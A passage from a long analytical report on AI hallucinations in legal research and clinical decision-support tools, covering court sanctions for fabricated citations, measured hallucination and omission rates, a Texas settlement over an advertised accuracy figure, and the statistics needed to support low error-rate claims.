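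She had used Irys, an AI platform for legal work, and told the court she had wrongly believed that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it "performed an internal cite check". The lead trial lawyer said he hadn't known that she used AI. *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) also reports the admission, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* adds that the firm filed corrected versions.

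Irys currently offers a citation checker called Cite Check. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, found that the company's documentation describes it as testing whether a citation exists, whether its details are accurate and whether the case is still good law. The documentation also describes a separate case search that uses CourtListener, and the company advertises that users don't need Westlaw. Brinsa notes that these materials don't establish which version the lawyer had or which functions were available to her.

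If the function was available, either she never ran it or it missed seven invented cases. The first explanation fits her account better. Tests of citation checkers can't reveal this weakness, because even a checker that finds every invented case in testing prevents nothing if the user wrongly believes it has already run. A developer can remove this risk by running the check automatically and refusing to export any document that fails.

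Sellers' assurances can encourage such mistakes. In LLRX, Charlotin describes a US case in which a party defended its reliance on Lexis+ AI by quoting the LexisNexis post about "hallucination-free" linked citations. In its filing, the party cited the platform's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined the attorney $3,500 and ordered him to inform the bar.

Charlotin does not name the case or say whether the false citations had links. LexisNexis's promise covered only linked citations, so it was false if the citations had links and the cited cases did not exist. If the citations had no links, the filer had misunderstood the promise. The filing's wording suggests at least some misunderstanding, because "citation accuracy" is much broader than what LexisNexis had promised.

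Charlotin also quotes a lawyer who had hesitated to use AI because of stories about invented cases. He went ahead after the company Eve gave several presentations to his firm and assured him that its program had safeguards to minimize hallucinations. Eve's website advertised an extra layer of safeguards under the slogan "Trust but Verify". The lawyer seems to have relied too heavily on Eve's assurance, since a program that minimizes errors can still make one in any given brief.

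### Corrections that leave the error in place

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense a brief. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and legal rules. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

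Suppose a brief says that *Harlow v. Denby* held that "a landlord who is late keeps nothing", but the opinion doesn't contain those words. If someone removes the quotation marks, the sentence will no longer fail a test of quotation fidelity, but it will still be false if *Harlow* held something else. The error will also be harder to catch, because code can't check a paraphrase word for word. An automated system that "repairs" failed quotations by turning them into paraphrases would create the same problem.

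The *Lacey* lawyers made a related mistake. Their brief had cited *Booth* for the claim that "California courts are especially skeptical" of certain privilege arguments. When Wilner told them that he couldn't find *Booth*, they kept the sentence but replaced the citation within hours with an Arizona Supreme Court decision. The new version they filed still contained about half a dozen other errors. The Arizona decision exists, so it would pass an existence check, but it is poor support for a claim about California courts, even if, as Wilner acknowledged, it relied partly on California law.

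They also replaced a false quotation from another case, *National Steel*, with words that appear in the opinion. Wilner found those words on page 483, but the brief still cited page 489. The lawyers' sworn corrections later cited page 477.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted invented cases but left the statements of law that depended on them. Vaquill AI reports that the court called this a cover-up rather than a correction. The penalties and fees totaled about $110,000, the largest sum in Charlotin's database for a US case involving a lawyer. The Westlaw tool in the Stanford audit may have done something similar automatically when it left out overruled cases but kept their rules.

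Errors can also enter after a check. A law firm employee said the amended *Lacey* brief changed only the placement of some screenshots, but it also added a string of random letters to the false *National Steel* quotation. The lawyer attributed the letters to a typing error and a technical glitch. In *Leiske*, a junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and the lead lawyer filed the brief without rechecking them, so any errors they missed or later edits introduced went to the court.

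A software gate has the same limitation, because its approval covers only the text it checked. Suppose it approves a sentence saying that a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the deposit unless the tenant left no forwarding address. If a lawyer, or a second model asked to shorten the brief, then deletes everything after "deposit", the approval no longer applies. A guarantee about a finished document therefore requires a check of the final version, and the system would have to withdraw its approval whenever a person or model edits a checked sentence.

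### The duty to verify

Courts have responded to these errors mainly by restating an old duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that existing law supports its arguments, or that there is a legitimate case for changing the law. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule does not mention AI and applies equally to a citation from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook.

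In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit said that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts", whatever tools they use. Confirming that a case exists is therefore only a small part of the duty, because the lawyer must also confirm what the case decided. The court cited the Stanford audit to support its point that lawyers need to understand a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from a trusted legal technology provider. It also held that Howe could not leave the supervision of AI-generated work to his staff.

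California courts have taken a similar position. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a San Diego judge said no court filing should contain unverified citations, whatever their source. In another case, an appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over fabricated quotations and misstated cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025), the judges held the lawyer who signed the brief responsible for its inaccuracies, whether or not AI had produced them.

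Courts don't punish every breach. In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), a lawyer cited a nonexistent case that Bloomberg Law had reported. Charlotin records that the court denied sanctions because the error was inadvertent and the lawyer had acted neither recklessly nor in bad faith. In *Leiske*, the judge fined the lawyer $2,500 but spared his firm, which had required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he knew the risk when he failed to check.

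The duty in effect makes the lawyer the last check before the court. Court records include false citations that lawyers failed to catch and someone later noticed, but not those that lawyers removed before filing. We therefore can't tell from these records how reliable either the lawyers or the tools are. The records do show that a seller can't make a system incapable of confabulation by telling users to verify its output, because some users won't.

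A better tool could still reduce the work of verification. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill AI, says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, if a lawyer knows that a tool copies its quotations directly from stored opinions, she can reasonably spend less time comparing their wording and more time reading the surrounding pages. That requires the seller to specify exactly which property the software guarantees and mark which passages it has checked.

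## Measured errors and a disputed accuracy claim in clinical decision support

A doctor may act on a recommendation within minutes, with the patient in the room, while a lawyer usually has days to check a brief before filing it. The doctor also can't withdraw a dose once the patient has swallowed it.

A legal research tool answers mainly from published documents, while a clinical tool also depends on the patient's own record of notes, test results and medicines. These records are often incomplete or out of date, and software that checks advice against a record can't tell whether the record is right. An empty allergy field, for example, may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

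Leaving out a fact can also do as much harm as inventing one. Suppose a tool recommends a suitable antibiotic for an infection and cites a sound guideline, but doesn't mention that the drug interacts with the patient's blood thinner. The patient may bleed even though every statement in the recommendation is true and properly cited.

### Pre-written, retrieved and generated advice

Some decision support software contains no language model. Experts write rules and messages in advance, and the software displays a message when a patient's data match a rule. For example, if the record lists the blood thinner warfarin and the doctor orders an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, the software displays a bleeding warning. It can display only the prewritten messages, so it can't invent a drug or a study.

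The system can still give wrong advice. If another hospital prescribed the warfarin and nobody added it to the record, no warning appears. If the patient stopped taking it a year ago but the list still includes it, the warning is mistaken.

A rule can also be wrong for the patients it covers. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of a tool used in African primary care, reports that the tool flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where somewhat lower readings are normal. A fixed rule written for sea level could make the same mistake, and would repeat it for every patient with that reading. But an expert who noticed the problem could correct the rule once for everyone, which is much harder to do with a language model.

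A different design retrieves approved text and displays it unchanged. *Promise or Precaution* describes the reference works UpToDate and DynaMed as curated summaries that doctors have to navigate on their own. Editors are responsible for every word, but a doctor in a hurry can still open the wrong page or apply an adult dose to a child.

The newest tools generate an answer. OpenEvidence, for example, takes a question in ordinary language and writes a reply with references. This saves the doctor from having to find and combine passages, but no editor has approved the reply. Wolters Kluwer's *Hallucination vs. confabulation* (2025) recommends limiting AI to trusted databases such as UpToDate, which the company publishes, "to reduce the risk of misinformation". Some sellers of legal tools made stronger claims for the same technique.

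### Invented and omitted content

The largest manual study of AI-written clinical notes tested a simple task in which the model was given its whole source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 turn transcripts of mock primary care consultations into notes. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors classed an error as major if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

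| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the share of relevant content that was omitted, because the transcripts include sentences that no note needs.

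Negations, which reversed what the doctor or patient had said, made up 30% of the hallucinations. They mostly appeared in the plan, the part of a note that sets out next steps for colleagues. A reader without the transcript may be unable to tell whether the note is right.

Better prompts greatly reduced major errors. One revision included instructions to record important negative findings and to write "unknown" where information was missing from the transcript. With this revision, major hallucinations fell from four to one across the 25 notes, and major omissions fell from 24 to ten. Another series of revisions cut major omissions from 61 to none, but two major hallucinations remained.

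The model made more major errors when it first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, although this method sounds safer. It produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for an ordinary structured prompt. Each additional step by a model is another chance to lose or distort information.

These figures don't describe any current product. GPT-4 is an old model, the averages include procedures that worked badly, and 25 consultations are too few to measure rare errors. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which used such prompts in its own product. Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions, so an error-free note is a higher standard than clinicians meet.

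Newer models still seem to omit more than they invent. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarizes a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, who found hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25.

Giving advice leaves more room for error than summarizing. In the African primary care study, evaluators reviewed 1,469 responses and found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 (3.4%). In 14 of these, the tool misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For instance, it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". The evaluators classed eight as contradicting the patient's notes. In one example, the tool stated that there were no signs of dehydration, although the notes didn't mention hydration. A checker that looked only for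 direct contradictions would miss that error. To catch it, the checker would have to require positive support for each claim.

Error rates can be much higher in emergencies. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested models on treatment decisions for acute stroke, where delay can destroy brain tissue. Dividing the work among several AI agents reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The remaining error rates are still far too high for anyone to act on the advice unchecked.

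*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that spread may come from differences in what researchers count. In the Asgari study, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, which corresponds to roughly 42 sentences per 100 notes. A hospital that sees only a percentage therefore can't tell how often its staff will encounter an error.

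### The dispute over Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies' choice of which errors to count became a legal matter in Texas. The Dallas company sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's 2024 press release on the settlement. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000".

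The state alleged that Pieces made false and misleading statements about the accuracy and safety of its products. Its investigation found that the advertised figures "were likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The announcement doesn't provide an alternative rate or explain how investigators reached that finding.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which didn't mention the safety of its products. It added that the rate relied on an independently developed classification of errors by severity because the industry had no common one.

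The agreement, announced on September 18, 2024, is an assurance of voluntary compliance. It imposes no financial penalty and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. During that time, Pieces must:

- define any accuracy measure that it advertises and disclose how it calculates it;
- avoid misrepresenting the accuracy of its products;
- tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the products are for, and what risks and limitations it knows of;
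- make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the output.

The settlement didn't establish whether the advertised rate was true. Even a true rate would have been hard to interpret unless readers knew what counted as severe and what the 100,000 referred to. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, they would contain at most about 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences, the maximum would be about 1,080. It's also unclear whether leaving a dangerous allergy out of a summary would have counted as a severe hallucination.

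Asgari and colleagues found about 650 major hallucinations per 100,000 sentences. Their software, task and definition of a serious error all differed from Pieces', so this doesn't refute Pieces' figure. A hospital couldn't have told how much of the gap came from a better product and how much from a narrower definition. Pieces would also have needed a very large test to support such a low rate. The state's disclosure terms address the definition problem, and the same information would help buyers of legal research tools.

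### Whether cited medical sources support the answer

Tools that answer general medical questions usually cite published sources. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether such sources support the statements attached to them. The researchers asked seven popular language models 800 common medical questions and used the program to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the program's results.

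Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. With GPT-4o, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported and nearly half of answers were not fully supported, even though web search gave it real documents to cite.

Those two figures for GPT-4o also suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, about 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. The actual share was much lower, so some answers probably contained several and many contained none. A doctor who checks one citation and finds that it supports the statement therefore has some reason to trust the rest of that answer, but good experience with past answers is a poorer guide to the next one.

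An unsupported statement can still be true. The models in this study are also now old, and newer ones may well answer more accurately. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 patient questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four answers were still misleading in 2026.

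Medical sources also have to suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats this as a separate requirement from whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. A trial in healthy adults may fully support a sentence about a drug's safety and still be a poor basis for treating a pregnant woman or a child with kidney disease. To detect this mismatch, a checker would have to compare the study's participants with the patient's record.

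### Retrieval-grounded tools in 2026

The most informative recent test of clinical tools measures the potential harm of their advice, whether or not they invented anything. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a generalist doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants written by physicians. For each case, specialists rated possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. A tool made a severe error if it recommended a severely harmful action or omitted an action whose absence could cause severe harm.

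In the version of the study with results from spring 2026, the researchers compared four widely used retrieval-grounded clinical tools with 20 language models. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. They also performed better than the general models when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

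This is good evidence that specialist tools can be safer than general ones, though even 2.9% is about one case in 34. The rates assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly, so they don't measure how many patients would be harmed. They may also make the products that doctors use look better than they are. The main tests sent questions directly to the software. When the researchers typed some of the cases into the products by hand, the scores were lower in every comparison they could make. They ran the manual tests on slightly different dates, which may explain part of the difference.

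Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. A gate can't prevent these because it can't supply a recommendation that the model never made. Prompts asking for more complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse.

The researchers also calculated that if a doctor took no action, this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any system tested. A tool that always abstained would help none of these patients, although a doctor who received "I don't know" could consult someone else if there were time. Low coverage is therefore a safety problem in medicine as well as an inconvenience.

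*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six general models. Each model scored higher for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for harm by wrong advice (0.61 at most). These scores are weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings in NOHARM because the judge was an AI model, Anthropic's Opus, that was also being tested.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared tools by doctors' preferences, using 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians saw pairs of anonymous answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to questions matched to their specialty. All three general models could search the web. In the main analysis, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer the more accurate one 25 percentage points more often than the less accurate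 one. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of verification and completeness.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. The researchers, who were not affiliated with the company, found a smaller lead on questions from an independent set. They also mention a rival study in which general tools did better than specialist ones. That study used 12 graders from one institution and questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each study may have favoured the kind of tool its questions came from.

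Neither result gives an error rate, since a physician may reasonably prefer an answer with one false statement to an answer with two. Every system also received favourable accuracy ratings when its answer was the longer of the two. The extra detail may make an answer more accurate or only make it look more careful.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

There is little direct evidence that citations help doctors catch errors, as they are meant to. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked answers by comparing them with their own knowledge and gut feeling or by questioning the model further. They also checked whether the cited sources were reliable, which gave them a sense of security. One used the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources.

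Recognizing a respected journal takes a few seconds and is a sensible first step, but it doesn't show that the article supports the recommendation. The models in the SourceCheckup study often cited sources that didn't support their claims. Doctors who check only the journal could accept a wrong recommendation more readily when it cites a reputable source than when it cites none. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* advises doctors to prefer tools that cite sources and then to evaluate those sources, which is sound advice if they have time to do the evaluation.

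In the OpenEvidence comparison, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five qualities, which leaves little time to open a source. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed only slightly better than chance about which answer was easier to verify (kappa 0.09). OpenEvidence's largest lead was on the quality of its sources, although the physicians in the main analysis saw no citations. Perhaps they judged the sources by the guidelines mentioned in the text, or by how authoritative it sounded.

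The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomized trial with 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote treatment plans for six cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those limited to conventional resources. But they often left out good recommendations the model had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

The trial was not designed to deliberately give physicians bad advice with convincing citations, so it can't show how well they reject such advice. The researchers warn that greater accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Citations could strengthen this tendency, called automation bias, by making an unchecked answer look already checked.

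Quotation by pointer can display the exact source passage beside each recommendation, which would let a doctor compare the two without opening another document. It would not help if the system omitted a warning about a blood thinner, because there would be no sentence on the screen for the doctor to question.

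## What evidence an elimination claim would need

A claim that a system cannot confabulate requires a proof about its design, while a claim that it confabulates in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers requires measurements of how often it does. Both kinds of claim can apply to the same program, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper about systems such as aircraft controls. Software doesn't wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But an incorrect program fails only on some inputs, and nobody knows which inputs will come next. Its failures therefore look random, and testers can estimate how often they occur.

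An error-free test can't prove that a tool is incapable of confabulation. If a research tool fabricates something in 1 of every 1,000 answers, it has an 82% chance of getting through 200 answers without an error, and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. Any error-free run, however long, would be likely at some error rate above zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistics paper on rare events, states that an observed rate of zero "should not be interpreted as proof that p=0", where *p* is the true rate.

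The exception is a system with so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. The lookup system of Kalai and colleagues comes close, because it answers only a fixed list of questions and some sums. A tool that accepts questions in ordinary language has too many inputs to test, and its model may answer the same question differently each time.

### What a proof has to contain

A proof that a design rules out an error needs five things:

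1. A precise property. "Free of hallucination" is too vague to prove, but "every linked citation opens the decision it names" is not.
2. A specification that settles the awkward cases, such as two decisions with the same name or an opinion that the court later withdrew.
3. An argument that covers every path by which text can reach the user, including footnotes, exported files and whatever the system displays when its database is offline.
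4. A stated trusted base.
5. Tests of each part of that base.

The promise that every linked citation exists can meet all five requirements, but the promise that every statement is supported fails at the specification:

| Requirement | "Every linked citation exists" | "Every statement is supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Each link opens the decision named | The cited source, read in context, backs each statement |
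| Specification | Name, volume, page, court and year match one record | No complete rule for when one passage of prose backs another |
| Output paths | One piece of code creates all links | Any sentence can make or imply a statement |
| Trusted base | Database, lookup and display code | The same, plus a claim extractor and a judge of support |
| Tests | Invented and ambiguous citations, audits of records | Error rates for the extractor and the judge |

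Only the display code can link a citation, and it does so only when the lookup returns exactly one matching record. Every link therefore leads to a record that matches the citation, whatever the model writes. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code, then test the lookup with thousands of invented citations, misspelled names and pairs of cases that share a name.

The database is harder to test. If auditors compare 3,000 randomly chosen records with the courts' own files and find no fakes, up to about 0.1% of the records could still be fake, or 10,000 in a database of ten million. The way records enter the database would provide better evidence, for example if the publisher accepts opinions only from the courts.

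### Where a proof of support stalls

Ackermann and Emanuilov solve the specification problem by reducing claims to triples, but they have to assume that their software extracts those triples perfectly. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) keep the claims in ordinary legal prose and count a claim as supported if the cited decision provides enough evidence to conclude that the claim represents it accurately. Ordinary code can't apply that definition, so the developer has to trust a language model to judge.

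Demir and Canbaz tested how well models judge whether a court decision supports a description of it, using 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote 3,396 short descriptions of the decisions in the style of the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the descriptions were supported, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something that the decision didn't address. Seven models then judged the descriptions, given the full opinion.

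The best accuracy was 97%, which still means about 100 wrong judgments, and models accepted some unsupported claims. Missing support was harder for them to detect than contradiction. The hardest descriptions mentioned a plausible precedent that the opinion never cites. These were presumably hardest because nothing in the opinion contradicts them, so the model has to notice that the precedent is absent from the whole text.

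Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since a model wrote the descriptions to specification. But the test was easier than real use because each model received the right opinion and a single, already isolated claim. The measured 97% can help show that unsupported statements are rare, but not that they can't occur.

### How many clean answers a low rate takes

Suppose a system makes an error in a share *p* of its answers, and testers check *n* independent answers. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

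(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

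| Clean answers | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, and 299,572 to support one below 1 in 100,000. The paper covers tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucinations. If a legal tool had answered all 202 of the Stanford audit's questions without a hallucination, its rate on such questions could still have been about 1.5%. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of less than 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 hallucination-free summaries or sentences to support, depending on which the company was counting.

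A single error raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With one error in 3,000 answers, the tester can claim only that the rate is below about 0.16%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester would need about 4,700 answers with still only one error.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If testers write 300 questions and reword each one ten ways, a tool that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 3,000 answers then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.19%.

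### When graders miss errors

The rule of three assumes that answers counted as clean contain no errors, but testers know only that their graders found none. If graders catch 84% of errors, a system with an error rate of *p* appears to have a rate of 0.84*p*. The bound becomes 3/(0.84*n*), so supporting an upper bound of 0.1% takes about 3,570 answers instead of 3,000.

Two automated checkers have achieved about that catch rate. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in briefs, and the code check by Răduță and colleagues flagged 84.2% of the answers that contained a hallucination. More than half of each checker's flags were false alarms, so an expert would have to review them before anyone counted the errors.

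The adjustment is small only if graders miss errors at random. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of wrong pincites, and at that catch rate the requirement rises to about 5,700 answers. If graders never notice some kind of error, such as relying on a rule that a legislature has quietly repealed, no number of answers that pass grading can limit how often that error might occur.

Testers can measure how often graders catch errors by planting known errors of each kind among the answers. Agreement between graders, such as the 85.4% in the Stanford audit, doesn't measure this, because two graders can agree when both have missed the same error.

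### Designing the test

Testers should publish their questions, their definition of an error and the planned number of answers before they start, as Magesh and colleagues did with their questions. Otherwise a seller can repeat the test with new questions until the tool makes no errors, then publish only that result. A tool with an error rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error, but if the seller tries 14 different sets of 3,000, the chance of at least one error-free set is more than 50%.

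The right test questions depend on the claim. To estimate how often users will encounter errors, testers need a random sample of real questions. Kaur shows that finding no errors on one set of questions places no limit on the error rate for another unless something links the two. Test sets may not resemble real use. For example, prompts in two popular sets of harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to others in their own set as to 9,089 real user queries.

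A random sample will include few questions of any rare kind. If 1% of a tool's questions concern recently amended statutes, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 answers are free of errors, the error rate on that subject could still be nearly 10%. Testers therefore also need a set of hard questions, including some with false premises, and should report those results separately.

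Hard questions are useful only if they expose bad systems. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would mean trying the questions on a system known to confabulate. Suppose a team of experts, adapting its questions as it goes, finds an error in 90% of bad systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. Finding no errors would then favor an acceptable system over a bad one as strongly as about 4,400 error-free answers to ordinary questions would favor an error rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. But the whole search counts as one trial, however many questions the team asks, because each question depends on the answers before it.

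The graders should be experts who don't work for the seller and don't know which product produced each answer. Magesh and colleagues rejected the common practice of letting AI tools check themselves, which they considered unsuitable for legal answers.

Testers also need to report coverage, because only the questions a tool answers count towards *n*. If a tool answers 300 of 3,000 questions without an error and declines the rest, the upper bound on its error rate per answer is 1%, not 0.1%.

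The result applies only to the version tested. As with conformal filtering, a statistical guarantee can fail when the questions change. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that the Learn then Test method stayed within its guaranteed error rate in all 190 evaluations where the new items resembled those used for calibration. In a test on a different kind of item, its 99% guarantee failed in 30% of repeated trials.

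A seller who changes the model, the search method or the prompt therefore needs a new test. Răduță and colleagues propose testing each repair on a fixed set of cases, then on a small share of real traffic, such as 10%, with an automatic return to the old version if quality falls. This is a sensible way to catch large failures, but the fixed set in their example has only 50 cases, and passing all 50 is still consistent with an error rate of about 6%. A proof about linked citations doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds when the model changes, which is a practical advantage for companies that update their products every few weeks.

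Finally, testers should examine the text that users see. A system might match every citation in an internal test, but the export to a word processor might then drop the marks that distinguish checked passages from unchecked ones. If the seller's claim covers finished briefs, the test has to include the lawyers' changes, as the trial with 127 law students did.

### Combining proof and measurement

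Testing alone cannot practically establish extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would take more than a million years on average to observe one failure with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

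Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, such as a proof, a test, an inspection or a record of past use. Reviewers can then challenge individual steps. A safety case for linked citations might include a proof about the display code, tests of the lookup, an audit of the database and a plan for handling reported failures.

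One way to combine these kinds of evidence suits a system with an unreliable model and a simple gate. Suppose tests show that the model invents a citation in 2% of its answers. After reading and testing the gate's code, engineers judge that it has a 1% chance of containing any flaw. A gate with no flaw blocks every invented citation, and the engineers assume, as the worst case, that a flawed gate blocks none. The probability that the next answer contains an invented citation is then at most 1% × 2%, or 1 in 5,000.

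This calculation avoids a weakness in multiplying the miss rates of several checks, which assumes that the checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can show this for separately written programs at very low failure rates. The calculation doesn't need to assume that the gate and the model fail independently, because it already treats a flawed gate as missing everything. It does require that the engineers' doubts about the gate be unrelated to how often the model errs.

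The weak point is the 1%, which is an expert judgment. Users also wouldn't observe a rate of 1 in 5,000. Most probably the gate works and they never see an invented citation, but there is a small chance that it fails and they see one in every 50 answers.

How much confidence a test with no failures justifies also depends on what is known about the system's design. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use everything they know when an event has not yet occurred in their data. For example, 200 answers without an invented citation justify more confidence in a tool whose code blocks unmatched citations than in a model working from memory.

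A safety case for the promise that every statement is supported would have to rely mainly on measured error rates, since no gate for ordinary prose has been proven to catch every unsupported statement. It could justify a claim that unsupported statements are rare in a particular use, which would be enough for many buyers.

### What advertising law asks of sellers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement states how much evidence there is, for instance that tests show 99% accuracy, the company must have at least that evidence. In other cases, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of obtaining the evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate.

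In 2025 the FTC applied this rule to Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. The resulting order requires the company to have reliable evidence for future claims about how well such products work. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies also requires that company to define any measure it advertises and disclose how it is calculated.

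The FTC judges an advertisement by what a reasonable member of its audience would take it to mean. So if lawyers reasonably take "hallucination-free" to mean that the cited cases support the answer, evidence that the cases exist is not enough. The rule of three is a statistical guide rather than a legal test, because the law doesn't prescribe a sample size.

### Cost and the comparison with people

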